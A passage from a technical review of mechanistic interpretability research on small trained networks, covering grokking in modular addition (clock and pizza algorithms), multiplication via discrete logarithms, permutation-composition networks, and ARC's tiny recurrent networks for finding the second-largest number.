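The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter a little at each step of training. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than the circle algorithm does, so once both solutions fit the training pairs, weight decay pushes the network towards the circle algorithm. Without weight decay or some other technique that discourages complicated solutions, the networks never grokked. The amount of data matters too, because each extra pair increases the weights needed for memorising but not those needed for the circle algorithm. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 passes.

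*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in a simpler network that adds modulo 23. It divides generalisation into two stages. In the first, weight decay removes stray frequencies from each neuron while the main frequency continues to grow. In the second, weight decay dominates and accuracy slowly rises towards 100%. The paper also reports that, during memorisation, the network first learns pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs drops to zero before it learns them.

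How easy the network was to understand depended partly on when in training it was examined. Halfway through the flat stretch, it had the same number of parameters, the same task and the same perfect accuracy on its training pairs as at the end of training, but its weights held a mixture of two solutions. That mixture, rather than the network's size or task, would have made it much messier to reverse-engineer at that point.

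### Clock and pizza

In step 2 of the original account, attention does part of the multiplying. It can do this because an attention head multiplies its attention weights by the contents of each position, and both can depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with attention weights fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. Fixing the weights turns attention into a plain average, which can't multiply the inputs together. The networks with fixed weights also learned to add perfectly.

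The average of two points on a circle is the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, that point lies in the direction of four and a half sevenths of a turn. Doubling this angle gives nine sevenths, or two sevenths after a full turn, which is the position of the correct answer, 2. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at one seventh of a turn, which also doubles to two sevenths. All the midpoints for a given answer lie on a line through the centre, and the area around that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. Zhong and colleagues therefore called this method the pizza algorithm and the original one the clock.

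The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock does not. If two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. This shows up in the scores:

- clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the extra factor is 0.90, and the right answer scores 0.34 higher than the next-best answers. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer, the factor is 0.22 and the margin is only 0.08. Other frequencies make up for this. At frequency 2, for example, the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the embedding of a network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. For a circle isolated in this way, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the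 clock formula about 75%.

They then built networks whose attention was partly fixed and partly free. Freer attention made the clock more likely, and a wider network made the pizza more likely. Some networks seemed to use both at once.

Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed the test for circles. The test was strict, so some of the rest may have nearly passed, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

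### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

In the pizza account, the hidden layer doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues established this by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues later worked out how the layer does it, in a transformer with fixed attention that adds modulo 59.

Nearly every one of its neurons works mainly at a single frequency. As the inputs vary, the sum that goes into a neuron follows a wave, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), multiplied by the pizza factor. The phase φ is the wave's shift, and it differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's effect on the logit for c follows another wave, cos(wc + ψ). Yip and colleagues found that ψ is almost exactly 2φ, and that the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

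These two patterns are what the layer needs. ReLU cuts off the bottom half of each incoming wave, and a wave without its bottom half contains a weaker wave at twice the frequency. Adding up many neurons with different phases and doubled output phases keeps the double-frequency part and cancels the rest. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would be an integral with an exact value:

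∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score from step 3. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases come within about 18% of the integral, and sixteen come within about 4%.

The network that Yip and colleagues studied has over a hundred neurons at frequency 12, where its error is 5%. At its other three frequencies the error is between 3% and 5%. That many neurons would have a much smaller error if their phases were evenly spaced, so the uneven spacing is probably what limits them. Without running every input, Yip and colleagues could only prove that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap between these bounds and the measured errors to an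 incomplete understanding of the integration. When there are too many rectangles in one place and too few in the next, the errors partly cancel, and the researchers had no quick way to calculate by how much.

They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting points, bringing the total to 151. In 100 of these, each neuron's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. Among the 100, the doubled phases held closely at every key frequency in 78 networks, and the phases were roughly evenly spread in 54. The integration error was below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency. The explanation therefore typically holds for these networks, but not always, even though all 151 had the same architecture and task.

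Yip and colleagues also explained why their network's logits looked like those of the clock algorithm even though it could not use attention to multiply. The clock formula fitted the logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (a measure of fit, at most 1) of 0.98 against 0.86. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This second response adds most to the right answer when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest, and so makes the final logits look like a clock's. Clock-like logits, including the 95% fit in the original account, are therefore poor evidence that a network runs the clock algorithm.

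He and colleagues provide independent support. They found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in a network with no attention. After training, they also replaced ReLU with other functions without changing any weights. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value |x| or with x², but accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. The integral predicts this because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x half cancels across neurons, so only the symmetrical |x| half affects the output.

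They also calculated the scores that such a network should produce in an idealised case, with x² in place of ReLU and every frequency equally represented. Up to a common factor, the right answer gets p/2 − 1, two wrong answers (the remainders of 2a and 2b) get p/4 − 1, and the other wrong answers get −1. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 gets 2.5, while 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) get 0.75. The pizza factor causes these two false peaks, which remain however many neurons the network has but are always lower than the true peak.

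### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method, though they had seemed to show that a single task can lead to quite different algorithms. The method is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder narrows it down to a set of equally spaced numbers, and the two sets have only 10 in common.

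This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 can't be factored this way, but the neurons can do something similar. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron that responds to one number also responds to those 8 and 16 away. At frequency 35, the neighbours are 42 apart. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a loose group, and only the right answer is near the middle of every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with and without attention, with one to four layers. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it exactly, as expected if the theorem is the right comparison.

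The theory also predicts that if a network's frequencies are random, their number only has to grow with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the theorem implies that four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by at least a tenth of its own value. Twelve frequencies give at least the same chance of a margin of half its value. The networks of Nanda and colleagues use three to five frequencies, which is in a plausible range.

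This account unifies the networks by describing them in less detail. It doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, so it is equally compatible with the clock and the pizza, and it does not replace the explanation of the hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues examined that question separately and found that the sum going into a first-layer neuron is nearly always a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. Nanda and colleagues had found products, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations after ReLU, which creates products out of plain sums.

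In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the shape that the input pairs form as they enter the hidden layer, which would be a ring if attention had already added the angles and a disc if it had only added the two points. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock, and found a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. By their measures, transformers with free and with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable. A design that received a and b side by side, without adding them first, was clearly different and formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

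Nanda and colleagues' measurements of their own network support the same conclusion. In each head, the attention weight on a is about one half, plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. The remaining weight goes to b. The head's output is therefore the average of two terms, one for each input, plus a correction that contains products of waves. The clock algorithm depends on these products. But two of the four heads have opposite waves and nearly identical outputs, so their corrections cancel and leave a plain sum. The other two heads supply products at one frequency each, 35 and 52. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, attention supplies almost no products, so the hidden layer has to create them, as it does in a pizza network.

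The original network is therefore at most partly a clock. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues may go too far in saying that clocks don't occur. They did not test the original network, and they trained their own networks with a modulus of 59, on 90% of the pairs, and with weight decay applied differently. The differences they found between free and fixed attention were small but statistically significant, and some neurons in the networks with free attention received products. They describe free attention as a weak extra source of multiplication, which also fits the measurements from the original network.

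### What has stood since 2023

Studies from 2026 found the same mechanism in new settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a network that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. Its attention layer supplies plain waves in each number, and the products of waves appear in its hidden layer. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a network that learned modular addition as one part of a larger arithmetic task. One of its neurons, at frequency 11, almost perfectly matches a formula that Andrey Gromov derived for simpler networks in 2023.

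*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general proof of the averaging explanation of the hidden layer. According to the proof, a ReLU network whose weights are cosines with random phases adds correctly modulo any odd prime, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The waves for a and b can have different phases, as long as each neuron's output phase is their sum. The doubled phase that Yip and colleagues observed is the special case in which the two phases are equal. When the phases are independent, the pizza factor averages out, so inputs on opposite sides of the circle cause no particular trouble.

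Three of the four steps in the original account have needed little correction for networks with circular embeddings. The embeddings are waves, the output matrices score each answer with a cosine, and the network adds up the scores from different frequencies. The explanation of how the network combines a and b has changed the most. Nanda and colleagues attributed this step to both attention and the hidden layer, but the later work attributes it mostly to the hidden layer. The ablation tests did not reveal this because they checked which quantities the network computes, and the clock and pizza algorithms produce nearly the same ones.

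The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses every available frequency, while adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues were the first to show how to cause this switch, but they do not know why it happens. They also do not know how many neurons a network needs for each frequency, which they think is necessary to understand the task fully.

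## Networks of similar size on harder mathematics

We can test whether the modular-addition network was understandable because of its size or its task by keeping the size and changing the task. Researchers have done this with multiplication modulo a prime and with permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. The main networks in these studies have about 140,000 to 230,000 parameters, and their tasks have about 9,400 to 14,400 possible input pairs. Both ranges are fairly close to the figures for the addition network.

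### Multiplication as disguised addition

In the first results, multiplication looked much messier than addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to multiply modulo 97 and applied the Fourier transform that had revealed the circles in addition networks. An addition network's embedding contains a handful of frequencies, but these embeddings contained every frequency in roughly equal amounts, with cosines much stronger than sines. Furuta and colleagues did not try to work out the full algorithm.

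*The Discrete-Log Clock* traces the mess to the order in which the analysis lists the numbers. A Fourier transform looks for waves as the input runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. That order suits addition, where each step adds 1. In multiplication, the natural step is to multiply by a fixed number. Modulo 7, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Every number from 1 to 6 is therefore a power of 3, and that power is its discrete logarithm:

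| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm (base 3, modulo 7) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Two numbers can be multiplied modulo 7 by adding their logarithms, which here are exponents of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5 when divided by 7.) The logarithms wrap around at 6, so for 4 times 5 they add up to 9, which wraps to 3, the logarithm of 6. Multiplication modulo 7 is thus addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed. The same method works for every prime, and the powers of 3 also run through all the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Zero has no logarithm, so the paper leaves it out.

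The paper's transformer has the same design and training settings as the addition network, and nearly the same number of parameters. It memorised its training pairs within about 500 passes and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. The table compares the Fourier transform's results for the two orders. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every frequency is equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates.

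| Measurement | Ordinary order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. At frequency 56, adding 1 to the logarithm moves halfway around the circle, so this wave distinguishes only even logarithms from odd ones.

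A theorem about Gauss sums explains why the earlier spectrum was so flat. The values of a sine and a cosine of the logarithm, listed in ordinary order, together contain exactly equal amounts of every ordinary frequency. A perfectly tidy multiplication network should therefore look perfectly dense under the wrong transform. The strong cosines may have a similar cause. A wave with an even frequency in the logarithm has the same value at a and −a, as a cosine does, and three of the four frequencies above are even.

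Furuta and colleagues had also found some evidence for this account without setting out to. They took a transformer trained on addition, froze everything except the embedding and the output matrix, and trained those two on multiplication. With few training pairs, this network generalised sooner than one trained from scratch, and so did a network transferred from multiplication to addition. Reusing the embedding instead made things worse. We would expect both results if the addition and multiplication networks add angles in the same way and differ only in the tables that turn numbers into angles and back. A failure to transfer isn't reliable evidence that two networks work differently, though, because a frozen subtraction network did not even help with subtraction.

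The idea of using the logarithm predates 2026. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) wrote down weights that multiply by adding logarithms, and found similar waves in a trained network of 500 neurons after reordering its weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* says that Doshi, He and colleagues analysed their networks with the ordinary transform, which seems wrong. Their solution does use every frequency, but these are frequencies of the logarithm, and simple addition networks without a trainable embedding also use every frequency. The newer paper adds that a standard transformer needs only a few frequencies.

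The paper's account is also less complete than the best accounts of addition. It relies on patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations, and it attributes the combining step to attention and the hidden layer together, as the first account of addition did. The pattern appeared for all ten primes tested between 59 and 113, but for only about 80% of the random starting points tried with the prime 113.

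Multiplication is also a weaker test of the task explanation than it seems. The network receives its inputs as symbols with no built-in order, so multiplying the numbers from 1 to 112 is the same task for it as adding modulo 112 under different names, and is harder only for the person reading the weights.

Other formulas can't be reduced to addition in this way. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks learn a formula in a and b if it amounts to transforming each number separately, adding the results and transforming the sum. Multiplication qualifies, and so does (a + b)². With 30% of the pairs for training, the transformers of Furuta and colleagues learned (a + b)² but not a² + ab + b², which has just one ab fewer. Furuta and colleagues found no sparse set of frequencies for the second formula. This is little evidence about whether the network could be understood, because it had not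 learned a general method for anyone to find.

### Permutations and their matrices

Composing two permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out one and then the other. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group. In a group, any two operations combine into another operation in the group, bracketing a chain of operations differently doesn't change the result, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, but the order of permutations matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two first gives CAB. Addition gives the same result in either order, so renaming the permutations cannot turn this task into addition.

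Mathematicians often study groups through representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The frequencies in the addition network are representations, because a 2 × 2 matrix of sines and cosines describes a rotation. Two representations matter most for permutations of five objects:

- The sign representation is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does.
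- The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, which show how the permutation rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. (Three such points form a triangle in two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron in three.)

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to compose these permutations. Their main network has no attention, only an embedding table for each of its two inputs, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output matrix, with about 142,000 parameters in total. Because no ReLU comes between the embeddings and the hidden layer, the embedding tables can be multiplied by the hidden layer's weights in advance. This leaves 46,080 numbers that fully determine the network's output.

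In the three-step algorithm they proposed, the embeddings turn the permutations a and b into matrices, the hidden layer multiplies the two matrices, and the output matrix compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer c. For the standard representation, the score is the number of objects that c sends to the right place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong answer scores at most 2, because two different permutations of five objects agree on at most three of them. The sign representation adds 1 to the score if c has the right sign and subtracts 1 otherwise. An answer that sends three objects to the right place is one swap away from the correct answer, so it always has the wrong sign and loses a point.

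In the main network, 119 neurons work with the standard representation, 7 with the sign, and 2 are never active. The two scores explain about 85% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with these scores lowers the loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons, many of the smaller networks failed to generalise, but all that did seemed to use the same algorithm.

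The explanation is weakest for the hidden layer. The product of the two matrices accounts for only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices for a and b account for 77% and the remaining 12% is unexplained. Ablations indicated that only the product matters for the answer, but Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in detail how ReLU neurons multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

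### What a single neuron computes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design and disputed that they multiply matrices. In their account, a neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets and checks whether two classes match. For example, sorting permutations by where they send the first object gives five classes of 24.

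For example, suppose a neuron checks whether two successive shuffles of a row of five cards move the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves the card to some position, and the second must then move it to position 5. The neuron's weights give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its input is the value of the position from which the second shuffle takes the card for position 5, minus the value of the position where the first shuffle puts the card from position 1.

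Suppose the first shuffle moves the card to position 2. If the second shuffle fills position 5 from position 2, the neuron's input is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron stays inactive. If it fills position 5 from position 1, the input is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron activates, which shows that the card is not in position 5. If it fills position 5 from position 4, the input is −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron doesn't detect the mismatch. Another neuron with the signs reversed can detect it. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of card and final position, and together they identify the permutation.

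For each neuron, Stander and colleagues looked for the best-fitting classes among all 156 smaller groups inside the group of 120. More than 99% of the neurons fitted some set of classes at least modestly, and most of those fitted almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not fit left the accuracy unchanged. They found the same pattern in 100 networks, each with about 1.2 million parameters, that compose permutations of six objects.

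The two accounts therefore differ on what a neuron does. Chughtai and colleagues say it contributes to a matrix product, while Stander and colleagues say it compares two labels. The logits can't show which account is right, because counting the objects that an answer sends to the right place gives the same scores either way. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They concluded that the networks appear to use representations only because functions that are constant on cosets tend to be built from a few of them.

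### A proof for about half the networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks with 128 hidden neurons and found that both descriptions of single neurons were correct but left out how the neurons fit together. In the networks that follow the pattern, each standard neuron corresponds to a pair of the five points in four-dimensional space, and all 25 pairs are present. The position values come from measuring the points along one direction, which all the neurons share, so they all use the same five values.

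These facts explain why the answer is right. Each possible answer consists of five claims, such as "the card in position 1 ends up in position 5". An active neuron indicates that a particular claim is false, and it lowers the logit of every answer containing that claim. All five claims of the right answer are true, so its logit is not lowered. For a wrong answer, the inputs to its five neurons always add up to zero, because each position's value is added once and subtracted once. If the five values all differ, some of these inputs are not zero, so at least one must be positive. That is enough to lower the wrong answer's logit, even though ReLU sets the negative inputs to zero. For example, if the wrong answer exchanges the cards that the first shuffle moved to positions 1 and 2, two of the inputs are 2 and −2 and the rest are 0, so its logit falls by 2.

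The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation far more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, a question they had left open. The other representation needs a set of at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons, whereas the standard one needs 25. The largest representation would need 400 neurons, and none of 50 networks learned it.

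Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the real one can differ from it. Because of the symmetry, the program has to run the idealised network on only one pair of permutations instead of 14,400. The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but for about half of them it could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

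The proof based on cosets gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The coset account doesn't specify which values a neuron assigns to its classes, and some values that fit the account would make the network fail. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, since it treats the hidden layer as a black box. They acknowledge that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because someone else might find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof.

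Wu and colleagues also showed that Stander and colleagues' other tests could not have confirmed the coset account. These tests included swapping the two embeddings, reversing the sign of one of them, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to those networks, because addition modulo a prime contains no smaller groups that could supply useful cosets. Yet every test changed performance in the same direction as before. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses Stander and colleagues' task and training set-up, still credits them with reverse-engineering their networks.

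### Better mathematics or a harder task?

In both cases, how clear a network looked depended on the mathematics researchers used to describe it. Listing the numbers in a different order raised the count of single-frequency neurons in the multiplication network from 0 to 496 without changing any weights. With permutations, using the five points made short proofs possible for networks on which the coset account had given no guarantee. When a network looks opaque, the reason may often be that nobody has yet tried the right description.

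But the permutation networks may also be harder to understand because their task is harder. Chughtai and colleagues used the same method to analyze networks trained on addition modulo 113 and on permutations of five objects, averaging over four networks of each design. In the hidden layer, their account left 8% to 10% of the variance unexplained for addition and 11% to 15% for permutations. This difference is modest, and the embeddings showed the opposite pattern, with up to 5% unexplained for addition and less than 0.2% for permutations. Some of the unexplained variance in the hidden layer may also be due to an incomplete mathematical account, since Wu and colleagues describe what these neurons do in much more detail.

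Results for other mathematical groups further support the task explanation. The explanation by Wu and colleagues failed for 45% of the networks that compose permutations of five objects, 48% of those that compose permutations of four, and 78% of those restricted to the 60 even permutations of five. The last two groups have far fewer possible inputs than the first, so a smaller problem did not make the networks easier to explain. The networks for even permutations had 256 neurons, twice as many as the main ones, partly to make such failures rarer, but the extra neurons did not help much. Wu and colleagues found that networks more often left out some of the required pairs of points when a group's sets of points were large relative to the group.

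The explanation held for 55 of the 100 main networks and failed for 45. Neither the number of parameters nor the task can explain this split, because all 100 networks had the same design and learned the same task from the same training pairs. They differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached essentially perfect accuracy. In some of the failures, the neurons did not share a single direction, and these networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. Training probably left them with a worse solution that still gave the right answers.

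## Tiny recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

The permutation networks that proved hard to explain had about 142,000 parameters each, so their size could have been part of the difficulty. Size is a much less likely cause in AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks that ARC published in January 2026. These recurrent networks and transformers have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each does one of four simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC got stuck on the next largest one it studied in depth, which has 432. It doesn't report similar work on the sizes in between, so nobody knows at what size in that range the networks become hard to understand.

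ARC has spent by far the most time on the second-argmax task, which is to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Where the parameters are

A second-argmax network with d hidden neurons reads a list of n numbers one at a time. Its activations start at zero, and it has three weight matrices, here called I (input), R (recurrent) and O (output):

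- at each step, new activations = ReLU(R × old activations + I × new number)
- after the last step, logits = O × final activations

I has one weight per neuron, R has one from each neuron to every neuron, including itself, and O has one for each pair of position and neuron. The total is d + d² + nd weights.

| Neurons (d) | List length (n) | I | R | O | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
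|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 99.99% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 32 | 98.5% | 33% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 | 256 | 160 | 432 | 95.3% | 10% |

### Ten parameters and six regions

After rescaling, the trained ten-parameter network updates its two neurons as the hand-built one does, but with untidy values p, q, r and s in place of 1:

- new A = ReLU(x − pA + qB)
- new B = ReLU(−x + rA − sB)

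ARC checked that p and s are between 0 and 1 and that q and r are at least 1. Explaining most of the network's behaviour requires no other facts about these four numbers.

As long as the same neurons are active, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the inputs. The possible input pairs therefore fall into regions, each with its own linear formula. Suppose the first number, x, is positive. The first step sets A to x and B to 0. When the second number, y, comes in, A becomes ReLU(y − px) and B becomes ReLU(rx − y), which leaves three possibilities:

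- If y is below px, only B is active and the network picks the second position. This is correct, because px is at most x, so y is the smaller number.
- If y is above rx, only A is active and the network picks the first position. This is also correct, because rx is at least x.
- If y is between px and rx, both neurons are active and the answer depends on the balance between them.

A negative first number gives three more regions of the same kinds, for a total of six. The network can make mistakes only in the two middle regions, where both neurons are active. There, the difference between the logits is ax − by, where a and b are combinations of the weights. The network gets every pair right only if a and b are equal.

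Made-up values show how this can work with untidy weights. Suppose p is 0.9, r is 1.1, and A and B count equally in the logits. For the inputs 3 and 2.97, A ends at 2.97 − 2.7 = 0.27 and B at 3.3 − 2.97 = 0.33. B is larger, so the network correctly picks the second position. The two weights are off by the same amount in opposite directions, so their errors cancel. If r were 1.05, B would end at 0.18 and the network would pick the wrong position.

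In the trained network, a and b match to within about 1 part in 2,048 in both middle regions. If we plot the pairs on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that lies between the network's dividing line and the correct one. The mismatch between a and b tilts the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. Dividing by the 2π radians in a circle gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of pairs to be as precise.

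The explanation leaves almost no surprise about the network's accuracy, so nearly all of the 40 bits in the surprise accounting come from the explanation itself:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a and b in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each because 2,048 is 2^11

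The near-equality accounts for more than half the total. Training probably had to find it to reach such a low error rate, which is why ARC considers 40 bits plausibly equal to the amount of optimisation. The count is approximate. The four comparisons in the outer regions follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, so leaving them out would reduce the total to 36 bits.

In the hand-built network, p, q, r and s are all exactly 1. The middle regions then shrink to nothing, and the network does not depend on a chance cancellation. If the inputs are −1 and then −3, the first step sets A to ReLU(−1) = 0 and B to ReLU(1) = 1. The second step sets A to ReLU(−3 − 0 + 1) = 0 and B to ReLU(3 + 0 − 1) = 2. The logits are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks −3 as the smaller number.

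ARC calls its analysis "brute force" because it checks the regions one by one. This works for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The sign of the first number determines which neurons are active after the first step, and each later step could in principle activate any combination of them. That allows at most 8 activation patterns in the smallest network, 512 in the 32-parameter network and about 4 × 10^43 in the 432-parameter one. Most of these patterns never occur, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many to check. At 32 bits per parameter, the largest of the three networks takes up 13,824 bits, which is an upper limit on how much optimisation went into it. If each region takes one bit to check, an explanation that checks more than 13,824 regions can't count as full understanding.

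### Thirty-two parameters and their symmetries

The 32-parameter network is already too deep for ARC to accept a purely brute-force explanation. ARC's researchers reduced the number of cases using approximate symmetries, which are changes to the network or its inputs that leave the network's behaviour almost the same.

The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of A and B. The inputs 3 and 1 end with A at 0 and B at 2, while −3 and −1 end with A at 2 and B at 0. Any result proved for lists that start with a positive number therefore also holds for lists that start with a negative number, with the signs flipped and A and B swapped, so half the cases need no separate check.

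In a trained network, the two halves of such a pair match only roughly. A researcher can treat the match as exact, which saves computation but introduces an error, or can go through each half separately. Jacob Hilton's notes on the 32-parameter network, which ARC links to, contain two mechanistic estimates of its accuracy that rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. ARC tested the method by adding noise to the network's weights many times and averaging the squared error over the noisy versions. The method roughly matched random sampling. Based on surprise accounting, ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but it is less sure of that than it is for the ten-parameter network.

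The analysis also led to a hand-built network for lists of three that is 99.99% accurate, compared with about 98.5% for the trained network. Training evidently didn't produce the cleanest solution even at this size.

### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten steps, brute force was no longer an option, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. After rescaling, it found two, numbered 2 and 4, that take almost no input from the other fourteen. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives:

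- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

The sum N2 + N4 is the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. It starts at 0, before any input. If the sum is M when a new number x arrives, neuron 2 then holds M, the old maximum, and neuron 4 holds ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is the larger of M and x, so it is again the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive.

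Three more neurons build on this pair:

- new N7 = ReLU(−x + N2 + N4)
- new N6 = ReLU(−x + N2)
- new N1 = ReLU(−x + N2 + N4 + N6 − N7)

Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does almost the same, but it receives only N2, which does not yet include the previous number, so it compares the latest number with a maximum that leaves the previous one out. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum.

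Neuron 1 leaves out the third number from the end. Before the newest number arrives, N6 is the maximum of all the numbers so far except one, and N7 is the maximum of all of them, with the same number subtracted from each. N6 − N7 is therefore the leave-one-out maximum minus the full maximum. Adding N2 + N4, which equals the full maximum, leaves only the leave-one-out maximum. By the time neuron 1 uses this result, another number has arrived, so the omitted number has moved from second to third from the end.

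The table shows the five neurons, with rounded weights, as they read the numbers 2, 5, 1 and 3.

| Neuron | What it holds | After 2 | After 5 | After 1 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Maximum before the latest number | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Latest increase in the maximum | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Maximum, minus the latest number | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Maximum without the second-latest number, minus the latest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
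| 1 | Maximum without the third-latest number, minus the latest | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

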